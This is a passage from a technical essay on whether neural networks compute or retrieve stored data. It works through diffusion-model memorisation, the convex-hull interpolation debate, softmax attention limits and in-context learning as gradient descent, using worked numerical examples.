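| Noise level $\sigma$ | Current value | Weight on +1 | Average |
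|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.9999999999 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | | |

Each step computes an average, but the process ends at a stored item. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to a feedback loop. The closer the current image is to a training image, the more weight that training image gets, and the more strongly it pulls the current image towards itself. According to *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024), avoiding this collapse with the ideal denoiser and no other constraint requires the number of training images to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a small greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions.

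Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of the ideal denoiser in some useful way. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) show this by adding a controlled amount of error to a two-dimensional model. The ideal denoiser pulled sharply towards individual training points, while the error suppressed exact recall and produced a smoother flow that generalised. This does not explain why the errors of real models lead to sensible pictures rather than rubbish. Proposed explanations involve the network's design, its capacity and the length of training.

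Kamb and Ganguli's explanation is based on the design of convolutional networks, which process each pixel using only the pixels around it and apply the same rule at every position. The best denoiser under these two restrictions is again a softmax average, but it compares small patches instead of whole images. Different parts of the picture can therefore converge to patches from different training images.

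Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted denoiser can generate only those two. If the denoiser computes each pixel from only the 3-by-3 patch around it, it can generate any pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its patch. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in each patch have the colour of the middle one, but a single white pixel on a black background does not. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

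Every pixel in such an image is an exact copy of a pixel in the training data, so each pixel passes the identity test, but the image as a whole is new and fails it. The theory also predicts the individual images that trained networks produce. Given the same starting noise, its images matched those of convolutional networks with a median $r^2$ of at least 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement) on each of four sets of small images, counting only the better-matched of two network designs. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which occur because the details of distant parts of the image are determined independently.

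The match is weaker for a network that also has attention layers, which let distant parts of the image influence one another. The median $r^2$ was 0.77 for this network, compared with 0.48 for the unrestricted denoiser. Attention seemed to turn the patchwork into more coherent objects, but Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of this to later work.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, point to the length of training. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks needed about 100,000 training steps to generate good images, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, so networks trained on more photographs spent longer generating good images without copying. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found the same change in a single model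 trained on 16,384 images, which generated new images at first and reproduced training images after much longer training.

The capacity explanation draws on the Hopfield network. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) compares a diffusion model with an associative memory that has to store more items than it can hold. New valleys then appear in the landscape where nobody stored anything. Researchers call these valleys spurious states and consider them a defect in a memory. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) shows the change as the number of training points on a circle grows. With 2 points, the valleys were at the training points. With 9, some valleys appeared elsewhere, and with 1,000 the low ground formed a continuous band.

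Image models went through the same stages as their training sets grew. In between, they generated the same spurious images repeatedly, although no training image matched them. These images behave like stored items, but searching the training data for a match would miss this kind of recall.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it largely settled that large diffusion models don't memorise because training stops before they start to. The time needed to memorise grows in proportion to the size of the training set. They doubt that limited capacity explains the practical cases, since standard networks are large enough to memorise. They see the open question as what a model learns before it would start copying. They also separate novelty from fidelity, because a model that outputs pure noise never copies anything. Their own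 experiments used small images, and they say it is not entirely clear that all the findings carry over to larger models.

### When the average is not a valid answer

Squared error makes 0.46 the best answer to the noisy signal, but the transmitter can only send −1 or +1. If the receiver has to name the signal, 0.46 is always wrong and +1 is wrong only 27% of the time. The result changes even for the ordinary distance between the answer and the signal:

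| How the error counts | Expected error of 0.46 | Expected error of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Distance | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Squared error favours the blend because it penalises one large miss more than several small ones. The other two measures favour the more likely signal.

*Settling* makes the objection precise. Suppose the evidence supports two valid answers to a question in certain proportions, and the average weighted by those proportions is invalid. That average is still the best single answer under squared error. A larger or better-trained model would not help, because the fault is in the objective.

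*Settling* gives the example of a path from A to B with obstacles in between. One path passes the obstacles on one side, another passes them on the other, and the average of the two runs into them. In 100 such layouts, averaging never found a clear path. A method that removes noise step by step, as diffusion models do, found one every time. The paper's own method, which starts from the average and moves downhill on a landscape where invalid paths are high, found one 99 times.

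Repeated steps help here but did harm in the experiments of Smart and colleagues because the goals differ. In the two-signal table for a variance of 0.5, repeated steps moved the answer from 0.76 to 0.96. This raised the expected squared error but brought the answer closer to a signal the transmitter could have sent. The evidence from *Settling* is limited because its single author built the layouts by hand and gave the method a landscape that already encoded the obstacles. He leaves open whether a model could learn such a landscape for harder problems.

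His warning about complete transformers also applies to this theorem, which covers only cases where the average is itself the final answer. A language model usually outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software then selects one. If "left" and "right" are equally likely, the model can give each a probability of one half, and the text will still contain one of the two words.

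An average inside the network can also be more useful than a choice between stored values. Suppose the receiver gets a second, independent reading of −0.8 from the same signal. A later step that receives 0.46 from the first reading can use the noise level to recover the original 0.5, then add the two readings to get −0.3. The probability of −1 is then 65%, so the best guess changes. If the first step had passed on only +1, the later step would have had no information about how weak the evidence for it was. Averaging is therefore better at the first step even if the receiver must eventually choose −1 or +1.

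## Whether working outside the stored data shows computation

The noisy reading of 0.5 lay between the two stored signals, −1 and +1, but the reach test concerns queries that the stored items do not support. According to a well-known argument, neural networks face such queries almost all the time and still do well. If so, it seems they can't be lookup tables.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define a system as interpolating when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs or on its boundary, and as extrapolating when the input lies outside. They argue that new inputs with more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the hull, so the models people use must be extrapolating. Their geometry is right, but a lookup table that copies the stored entry nearest to the input extrapolates just as often.

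### Why new points fall outside the hull

If a store holds 100 numbers, a new number from the same source lies outside their hull only if it is a new highest or lowest value, which has a 2 in 101 chance. If the store instead holds 100 items of 100 independent numbers each, a new item lies outside the hull if any of its numbers is a new highest or lowest value in its position, which has about an 86% chance. An item can also lie outside without any new highest or lowest value, for example if all 100 of its numbers are fairly high.

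For a more precise result, Balestriero and colleagues use a theorem that the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi published in 1988. It concerns $N$ points drawn at random from the inside of a $d$-dimensional ball. When $d$ is large, there is almost certainly no point inside the hull of the others until $N$ gets close to $2^{d/2}$. Balestriero and colleagues put the threshold at

$$N=\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

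For 100 dimensions, $2^{50}/100$ is about 11 trillion. With fewer points than that, a new point is almost certain to fall outside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues also state the converse, that with more than 11 trillion points a new one will almost certainly fall inside the hull. The theorem doesn't support this, because it concerns when at least one point among trillions is likely to be inside the hull of the rest. That takes far fewer points than it takes for a typical new point to be inside. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies within 0.7% of its surface. For a point that far out to be in the hull, at least one stored point must lie in the cap that a flat cut through the point would slice off the ball. That cap contains less than $10^{-93}$ of the volume, so even $10^{90}$ stored points would almost certainly miss it, and their case is stronger than they claim.

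### Images and learned features

Photographs don't fill a ball evenly and may lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, but that wouldn't ensure that new photographs fall between old ones. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed to enclose a new one still grew exponentially. The number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. Data in a flat four-dimensional space remained easy to enclose, however many dimensions surrounded it.

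A circle shows why bending matters. Suppose we store points every 10° around a circle, starting at 0°. Their hull is a polygon with 36 sides, and the point at 35° lies outside it by 0.4% of the radius. Storing more points shrinks the gap but never closes it, because a new point on a circle is always outside the hull of the others. But the angle 35° is between 30° and 40°, so the same query counts as interpolation if we describe it by its angle and as extrapolation if we describe it by its position in the plane.

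Another hope is that new images fall inside the hull once a network has turned them into useful features. Balestriero and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with about a million images for training and 100,000 for testing. They converted each image into 512 numbers, picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

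| How they converted the images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weighted sums of the pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| An untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| A network trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A test image inside the hull on all 512 numbers is also inside it on any 30 of them, so the share of test images inside the hull can't be higher for all 512 than for 30. Training the network did not bring the test images into the hull.

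Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate and that, since these models perform very well, whether a new input lies inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will do on it. The second conclusion weakens any attempt to use the first as evidence of intelligence.

### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks Balestriero and colleagues measured the hull in the wrong space. A layer of 128 neurons gives 128 numbers per image, but those numbers may vary together in only a few independent ways, just as the two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on one angle.

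To count the independent ways, he used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network to classify images, and freeze it.
2. Train an autoencoder to rebuild the activity of the network's last hidden layer, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons in the autoencoder's middle layer.
3. Put the rebuilt activity back into the frozen network in place of the original.
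4. Find the narrowest middle layer at which the network classifies as well as before.

He tested the method on artificial data whose number of dimensions he had set, and it recovered that number. He then applied it to networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Between 4 and 8 dimensions were enough to preserve accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. In those dimensions, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. By Balestriero and colleagues' definition, these networks interpolate.

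The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each side's result follows largely from how many dimensions it counts. With many thousands of training points and fewer than ten dimensions, we should expect most new points to be inside the hull, regardless of what the network has learned. With hundreds of dimensions, we should expect them to be outside. In the ImageNet results, about 90% of test images were inside the hull in 10 dimensions even when the network was untrained.

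Balestriero and colleagues had also warned against using compressed data to judge which points lie inside the hull. They took the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. Eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all made the corners appear to lie among one another. Bonnasse-Gahot's third step partly addresses this concern, because the compressed version keeps the information the network uses for its task. But bending the compressed coordinates would preserve that information while changing which points are inside the hull, so the result still depends on the choice of coordinates.

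His most useful finding, which doesn't depend on who is right about the hull, is that a test image's distance from the nearest training image predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull. With 16 dimensions, about half of the test images fell inside, so he could compare the two groups. In both groups, the closer an image was to a training image, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly. The effect of being inside the hull was not consistent across his networks and data sets. The relationship with distance did not hold for some measures in one case, the simplest type of network on colour photographs, where the networks performed poorly anyway.

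Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that accuracy that falls with distance is typical of interpolation. We'd expect roughly this pattern from a system that relies on similar stored cases. But his networks were small by today's standards and sorted images into only ten classes.

### Later attempts to repair the definition

Engineers face the same problem when a program searches for the best design by consulting a trained network, because the search has to stay where the network's predictions are reliable. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the use of the hull for this purpose back to 1994. In light of the 2021 argument, it considers the plain hull too conservative and describes an enlarged one. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) applies the hull to a network's learned features, but uses a graded measure instead of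 a yes-or-no answer because a prediction at a point close to the hull might still be trustworthy.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides the region outside the hull in two. It uses "extrapolation" for reaching points in the same flat space as the data, and "hyperpolation" for reaching points outside that space. If all the data lie on a tabletop, extrapolation reaches points beyond the edge but level with the table, and hyperpolation reaches points above it.

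This distinction may explain an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus. He trained a small network on only even numbers to return its input unchanged. It worked for nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. If the network received the numbers as binary digits, the last digit was 0 in every training example. So 7, which is 111 in binary, lies outside the flat space of the training data, even though it lies between 6 and 8 on the number line.

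Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes Marcus's example and contrasts the position of Balestriero and colleagues with that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks interpolation should be judged along the curved surface on which natural data lie. Freeborn thinks both are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the surface but count as extrapolation when judged by the hull. He calls the dispute a proxy battle, in which people argue about interpolation because they lack an agreed account of understanding. He thinks deep networks are probably poor at extrapolating beyond that surface.

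### A nearest-neighbour table extrapolates too

A table that stores a million labelled points in 100 dimensions, and answers every query by copying the label of the nearest one, retrieves its answers and doesn't work them out. But if the points are spread as in the theorem, practically every new query lies outside their hull, so by this definition the table almost always extrapolates. Extrapolation in this sense is therefore not enough to show computation, because "computation" was meant to exclude copying a stored entry.

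The definition gives this result because it refers only to the stored points and the query, not to how the system arrives at its answer. If we show the same test image to a trained network and to someone who guesses the label by tossing a coin, both are extrapolating.

A strict lookup table never extrapolates, since it gives no answer to an unmatched query. This fact doesn't help classify attention, because a softmax head returns an output for every query.

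The corners of an eight-dimensional cube are the 256 strings of eight zeros and ones. If the table stores 255 of them with their correct answers, the missing string lies outside the convex hull of the rest. Given that string, the table picks at random one of its eight nearest neighbours, which each differ from it in a single digit, and copies that neighbour's answer.

| Question | Copying a nearest neighbour | Working it out |
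|---|---|---|
| Is the first digit a 1? | Right 7 times in 8 | Always right |
| Is the number of 1s even? | Never right | Always right |

The query is equally far outside the hull for both questions. Copying a neighbour's answer usually works for the first question, because only one of the eight neighbours has a different first digit. It always fails for the second, because changing any digit changes the answer. So we can't tell the table from the program by how far the query is from the hull. We have to check whether the answers are right and how the right answer varies among nearby cases.

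Defenders of the argument could reply that networks extrapolate *well*, while a nearest-neighbour table of photographs would do badly. That may be true, but then the evidence is the networks' accuracy, and the fact that the inputs lie outside the hull adds nothing to it. The table could also do quite well when similar images usually have the same label.

The argument of Balestriero and colleagues refutes the claim that networks work only because new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A sceptic can still say that networks rely on similarity to training cases, as Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest his networks do.

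### One hull for the keys and another for the values

An attention head stores keys and values, so "outside the stored data" can mean that the query lies outside the convex hull of the keys or that the right answer lies outside the convex hull of the values. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* describes attention as interpolation in the value space, while Balestriero and colleagues describe learning as extrapolation in the input space. Both descriptions can be true because they refer to different spaces.

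Take a store with keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4. Both records follow the rule "double it". Let the score for each key be −5 times its squared distance from the query, which makes the head sharp:

| Query | Double the query | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.15 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.00 |

For a query of 10, the head puts nearly all its weight on the key 2 and returns 4.00. Ordinary dot products give the same result, because scores of 10 and 20 put 99.995% of the weight on the second record. Spreading the weight more evenly would move the output further from 20, since equal weights give 3. Weights of −8 and 9 would give exactly 20, but softmax weights are never negative. A complete transformer could reach 20 in other ways, because it applies more operations before and after the average.

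A head can return the right answer for a query that lies outside the keys. Suppose the store records whether numbers are positive, with "no" for −1 and "yes" for 1. A sharp head given the query 10 correctly returns "yes". The right answer can also lie outside the hull of the values when the query lies between the keys. For example, a sine table might have entries only for 80° and 100°, both 0.985, but the sine of 90° is 1.

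| | Right answer inside the hull of the values | Right answer outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Query inside the hull of the keys** | Double 1.5 | Sine of 90° from the entries for 80° and 100° |
| **Query outside the hull of the keys** | Is 10 positive? | Double 10 |

A single head can get both cases in the left column right but neither case in the right column. The position of the answer among the values therefore limits it more than the position of the query among the keys. This also helps explain how image networks can do well on images outside the hull of their training inputs, since the answer is always one of a fixed list of labels, all of which occurred in training.

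In a real head, the query is probably outside the hull of the keys most of the time. For keys with 64 components, the threshold in the theorem is $2^{32}/64$, or about 67 million, which is far more than the number of tokens in a typical prompt. Queries and keys are not random points in a ball, so this is only a rough guide. If it is nearly right, a head that copies a single value usually does so for a query outside the hull.

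### Linear functions and outsized numbers

The doubling head fails because no choice of weights could give 20. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) studied similar-looking failures in *SSA* but explain them differently. They trained transformers from scratch on two tasks that require the model to infer a rule from its prompt. Most of the results come from a model with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and about 22.5 million parameters.

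In the first task, the model reads a sequence of numbers and judges whether all of them are positive, or whether at least one is. In the second, it reads examples of a linear function $f(x)=ax+b$, with a new $a$ and $b$ for each prompt, and predicts the function's value for another input. The training numbers all came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so very few had an absolute value above 3.

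On prompts like those in training, the models did both tasks almost perfectly. On the first task they also handled sequences much longer than any they had trained on. But performance dropped sharply when a sequence contained a number far outside the usual range. In one sequence, nearly all the attention went to the number 70, and the model labelled every number positive because 70 is. The model could recognise the signs of large numbers, since it got the sign right every time when given a single number, even when the researchers drew the numbers with a spread of 29.

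For the linear functions, Naim and colleagues kept the inputs ordinary and drew $a$ and $b$ from wider distributions. The last column of the table is simple arithmetic for comparison, and takes "spread" to mean the standard deviation:

| Spread of $a$ and $b$ | Average squared error of the model | Average squared error of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 50 |
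| 10 | 45.35 | 200 |

Two examples determine a straight line, so a program that solved for $a$ and $b$ would make no error at any spread. The model is clearly not doing that in general, but it still does very well at a spread of 3 and much better than a constant answer at 10. It seems to have learned a procedure that is accurate for a certain range of functions and gets steadily worse outside it, somewhat like the three-term formula for the sine.

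A single outsized input does more damage. When only the first input came from a wider distribution, the average squared error rose from 0.00006 at a spread of 1 to 0.50 at 30 and 2.20 at 100. Always answering 0 would give about 2. For the function $f(x)=x$, with 100 as the first input, the model answered as follows:

| Input | 100 | −1.09 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −1.21 | −0.28 | 2.15 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

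Naim and colleagues call this a complete failure, which is a little harsh because the prompt doesn't determine the first two answers. But the last three should have been exact, and they are off by 1.37, 0.70 and 0.23.

Their explanation is that softmax saturates. The model represents a number by multiplying a fixed vector by it, so a large number becomes a long vector and can get a very high score. When one score is far enough above the others, the head copies that item and gives the rest almost no weight, although the task requires several. Models with only attention layers failed in much the same way as complete transformers, and models with only feedforward layers couldn't learn from the prompt at all. Both results suggest that attention causes the failure.

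The case against softmax specifically is less clear. Naim and colleagues tried more than a dozen alternatives on the linear functions, including sparsemax, entmax, higher temperatures and linear attention, which doesn't exponentiate the scores. Ordinary softmax had the lowest error at every spread from 2 upwards. At a spread of 10, its error was 45, compared with 78 for sparsemax and 79 for linear attention. If exponentiation were the main problem, linear attention should have done better. Raising the temperature may have failed to help because a model can cancel it during training by making its queries and keys longer.

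They then designed their own replacement, Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA). It converts each score $s$ into

$$(1+b|s|)^{n}\ \text{ if } s\ge0,\qquad (1+b|s|)^{-n}\ \text{ if } s<0,$$

where the model learns $b$ and $n$, and then divides by the total as softmax does. Because this grows much more slowly than $e^s$, one high score can't take over so easily. SSA reduced the errors on both tasks and beat all the alternatives on the linear functions. A 114-million-parameter language model with SSA also predicted ordinary web text somewhat better than a softmax version, although the models were small and the training short. SSA still had trouble when the inputs and the functions both differed strongly from those in training.

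SSA's weights are also positive and add up to 1, so a head's output stays in the convex hull. In the doubling example with dot-product scores of 10 and 20, and $b=n=1$, the weights are 11/32 and 21/32, and the output is 3.31, which is further from 20 than softmax's 4.00. The improvement therefore comes from combining several items where softmax copied one. The "every" task needs items to be combined. If each positive number has the value 0 and each negative number the value 1, the average is above 0 exactly when some number is negative. A later step can get the answer from that average, whereas a head that copies the value of the largest number will miss a −1 elsewhere in the sequence.

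### Extrapolating beyond the support of the data

In Millière and Buckner's sense, extrapolation depends on support in the training data, so a point outside the hull may not count as extrapolation, and a point inside it may. The point at 35° on the circle is outside the hull of its neighbours but very well supported. Conversely, suppose a store follows the doubling rule but has only the keys 1 and 100, with values 2 and 200. A query of 50 is inside the hull of the keys, and its answer, 100, is inside the hull of the values, but no stored case is near it. The key 1 is slightly closer than the key 100, so a sharp head returns 2.

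The reach test requires a system to succeed on cases without support from similar stored cases, which is harder to establish than showing that a case lies outside the convex hull of the stored data. As with the rule test, researchers have to choose the measure of similarity beforehand. It also helps to report accuracy at several distances from the nearest stored case, as Bonnasse-Gahot did, because a system that relies on similar cases should become less accurate as that distance grows.

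*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits learned to recognise most printed digits fairly well but did poorly on the rest. Accuracy was higher for printed digits that were more similar to the training data, using a measure based on how the network's output responds to changes in its weights. Letters all had low similarity to the digits. The paper concludes that the network mostly memorises and interpolates.

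However, *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) points to a growing body of work in scientific computing in which networks generalise well much further from the training data than pessimistic theoretical guarantees imply. The paper proves that learning with polynomials or deep networks can extrapolate stably, over a distance that depends on how smooth the target function is. A smooth function is easier to continue past the data because it can't change direction suddenly. This complicates the reach test, since success at a moderate distance may be due as much to an easy target as to what the system has learned.

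One way to control for easy targets is to test a nearest-neighbour table, built from the same training data, on the same questions. On the strings of eight digits, the table would identify the first digit nearly as well as a program, so a network's success there would be weak evidence of computation. For missing strings, the table always gives the wrong answer about whether the number of 1s is even, so a network that answered correctly would be doing something the table can't. The comparison is fairest if the table can also use the network's own learned features to measure similarity. If the table then does as well as the network, most of the network's success comes from those features.

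A network can also perform well by learning a rule that matches the right one only in training. Freeborn points out that a network can compress its training data by relying on the wrong regularity, such as using a picture's background to identify the object in it. Such a network is not a lookup table, but it still fails when the background changes.

Millière and Buckner therefore recommend tests with new material, under conditions designed to exclude such shortcuts. One way is to control the training data. They cite models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject, so that "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" gave the same result. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", where the nearest noun is singular. The models still applied the correct rule when many words separated subject and verb.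 Since the researchers knew what was in the training text, they knew it contained no sentence of that kind to copy.

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show how it reached its answer, so Millière and Buckner also recommend changing its internal states and observing the effect. In one study they cite, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal vectors, and its subject–verb agreement got worse. This showed that the model was using that information, which correct answers could not have established, however far they were from the training data.

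## What scaling, several heads and many layers add to the average

With keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4, a sharp head returns 4.00 for a query of 10, although the rule "double it" gives 20. No softmax weights could produce more than 4. But a transformer then multiplies each head's output by a learned matrix, adds up the results from all the heads in the layer, and adds that sum to the token's current vector. A feedforward network and further layers then transform the result.

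### Subtracting one average from another

Rescaling alone still gives an average, but of rescaled values. Suppose a head averages the values 2 and 4, and the output matrix multiplies the result by 5. An output of 4 then contributes 20, and the contribution for any query lies between 10 and 20, just as if the head were averaging the values 10 and 20.

Two heads can do more than one because the layer can subtract one head's output from the other's. Suppose one head picks the record with key 2 and returns about 4, while the other picks the record with key 1 and returns about 2. If the matrices multiply the first output by 9 and the second by −8, weights that a single head could not use, the sum is about 36 − 16 = 20.

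Subtracting one head's output from another's also gives exclusive-or, which Richter and Wattenhofer proved no single average can represent. Each input, 0 or 1, serves as its own key and value. A head with the query 10 returns almost exactly the larger input, and one with the query −10 almost exactly the smaller. The first output minus the second is about 1 when the inputs differ and exactly 0 when they are equal. For the inputs 1 and 1, the hull of the values contains only 1, so the answer 0 lies outside it.

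The layer still has limits, but they are wider. With the multipliers 9 and −8, the sum stays between −14 and 20 for any query. These multipliers also suit only one query, and a query of 5 would need 4 and −3 instead.

Depth alone doesn't widen the range either. If layers only averaged, the second would average the averages from the first, and its output would stay inside the original hull. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* describes how each round of averaging shrinks the differences between vectors, so they drift towards one common vector. Adding each layer's output to the existing vector slows the drift but, according to the paper, doesn't stop it. In a 16-layer network for molecules, the vectors kept 51% of their initial diversity. They kept 73% when the network also learned gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that can scale a head's output down to nearly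 zero. According to the paper, language models should suffer less, because common tokens can absorb unwanted attention weight.

### Doubling with nearly flat weights

To double any query, the result has to grow with the query, which a head that picks one record can't manage. Nearly flat weights can do it. Multiplying the scores 10 and 20 by 0.01 gives 0.1 and 0.2, so the weights are about 0.475 and 0.525 and the output is 3.050. Almost all of that is the plain mean of the values, 3. Only the remaining 0.050 depends on the query, but it contains the answer:

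$$\frac{3.04996-3}{0.01}\times4=4.996\times4\approx19.98.$$

A second head can supply the 3, because a head whose scores are all zero returns the mean of the values. The learned matrices after the heads can multiply the first head's output by 400 and the second's by −400. All of these operations are standard in a transformer layer.

The method works because $e^s$ is close to $1+s$ when $s$ is small. If the scores are $\varepsilon q k_i$ for a small $\varepsilon$, and bars mark averages over the $n$ records, the head returns approximately

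$$\bar v+\varepsilon q\cdot\frac1n\sum_i(k_i-\bar k)\,v_i.$$

The sum, divided by $n$, is the covariance of keys and values, which measures how much the values rise as the keys do. Dividing the covariance, here 0.5, by the variance of the keys, 0.25, gives 2, the slope of the line that best fits the records. Dividing by 0.25 is the same as multiplying by 4, so the 4 comes from the spread of these keys.

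A matrix that always multiplies by 4 therefore gives wrong answers when the keys change. With keys 1 and 3 and values 2 and 6, the variance is 1, and the same steps give 79.7 instead of 20. Unless every prompt has keys with the same spread, some other part of the model must measure the spread and adjust the result. The method also works only if the line passes through zero. For the rule "double it and add 1", the values are 3 and 5, and the answer is again 19.98 instead of 21.

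Large queries cause trouble too, because the scores stop being small:

| Query | Double the query | Result of the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 19.98 |
| 100 | 200 | 184.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 400.0 |

The result can never exceed 400. A factor smaller than 0.01 would raise this limit but require a larger multiplier, and the multiplier magnifies errors. With a multiplier of 400, an error of 0.001 in the head's output becomes an error of 0.4 in the answer.

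Smart and colleagues prove a general version. If a head multiplies its scores by $\varepsilon$ and divides its values by $\varepsilon$, then as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the output approaches a mean term plus the output of linear attention, which uses the scores as weights, without a softmax. In their denoising task with flat surfaces, the points average to about zero, so the mean term nearly vanishes and no second head is needed to cancel it. Training gave the softmax head a score scale of 0.194, about a third of the linear version's, which flattened its weights, and enlarged its values by a similar factor to compensate.

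### The same sum as a step of learning

Linear attention has a second interpretation, as a way of learning from the examples in a prompt. Suppose a program wants to fit the rule $y=wx$ to the two records and starts with $w=0$. Half the sum of its squared errors is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\left[(w-2)^2+(2w-4)^2\right].$$

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the error. At $w=0$ the slope of $L$ is $-(1\times2+2\times4)=-10$. One step of size 1/5 takes $w$ from 0 to 2, so the prediction for a query of 10 is 20.

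For examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a step size $\eta$, the first step gives $w=\eta\sum_i x_iy_i$, so the prediction for a query $q$ is

$$wq=\eta\sum_i(q\,x_i)\,y_i.$$

This is a sum of stored values $y_i$, each weighted by the product of its key and the query, which is the sum linear attention computes. For the query 10, the weights are 10 and 20, the sum is $10\times2+20\times4=100$, and a fifth of that is 20. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives matrices that make a linear attention head take this step for any number of dimensions.

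Blending stored values by similarity and fitting a rule to the examples, then applying it, are two descriptions of the same arithmetic. von Oswald and colleagues accept that a single gradient descent step starting from zero is a form of kernel smoothing, but its weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, so the output can fall outside the convex hull of the stored values. They consider the smoothing view limited because it comes from looking at only one layer.

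The step size of 1/5 is $1/(1^2+2^2)$, so it depends on the keys, like the 4 in the previous example. A step of 1/10 would only bring $w$ to 1. Further layers can make up the difference, each taking another step. A layer has no slot in which to keep $w$, so it changes the records instead. From each stored output it subtracts what the rule so far predicts, and the next layer works on what is left:

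| Layers completed | Value under key 1 | Value under key 2 | Answer for the query 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 18.75 |

### What small trained models do

Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training produces this solution. Each prompt contained ten examples of a new random linear function with ten-dimensional inputs, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. On 10,000 unseen functions, a single trained layer of linear attention made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After a simple scale correction, the researchers could average the trained matrices with their hand-built ones without changing the error.

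The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when inputs came from a wider range than in training. The errors of both rose quickly and by the same amount, since a step size that suits one range is too large for a wider one. When the researchers repeatedly applied the trained layer to its own output, scaling each update by 0.75, its error kept falling over 50 repetitions, as it did for gradient descent. This is good evidence that the layer had learned an updating rule, because it had been trained for only a single application.

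Models with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They behaved much like a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the inputs as well as the outputs at each step, so that a single step size suits more directions. The deeper layers therefore worked with changed keys as well as changed values. In another experiment, a model with a feedforward network before its attention layer fitted sine waves by taking a gradient step on features that the feedforward network had computed.

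These models left out softmax, so the researchers tested adding it back. One softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer but still fell short. Their learned matrices contained unwanted terms of opposite sign that cancelled when added, so the heads were in effect subtracting one average from another.

Softmax can also help a model learn to copy. In ordinary text, an example's input and output are separate tokens, but the gradient step requires them in a single vector. Von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer model the inputs and outputs separately, and its error ended up matching one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the error dropped, the first layer's output for a token became highly sensitive to the next token and stayed insensitive to the others. The first layer was apparently looking up each output and copying it next to its input, and the second was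 using these pairs to calculate the regression. The researchers couldn't train this model with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax there, which learns to copy easily.

### Do large language models learn this way?

The mathematical results for small models have held up. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer that minimizes training error on such tasks implements one gradient step. *Context Collapse* (2026) credits Ahn and colleagues with showing that each layer in a stack can perform one gradient step.

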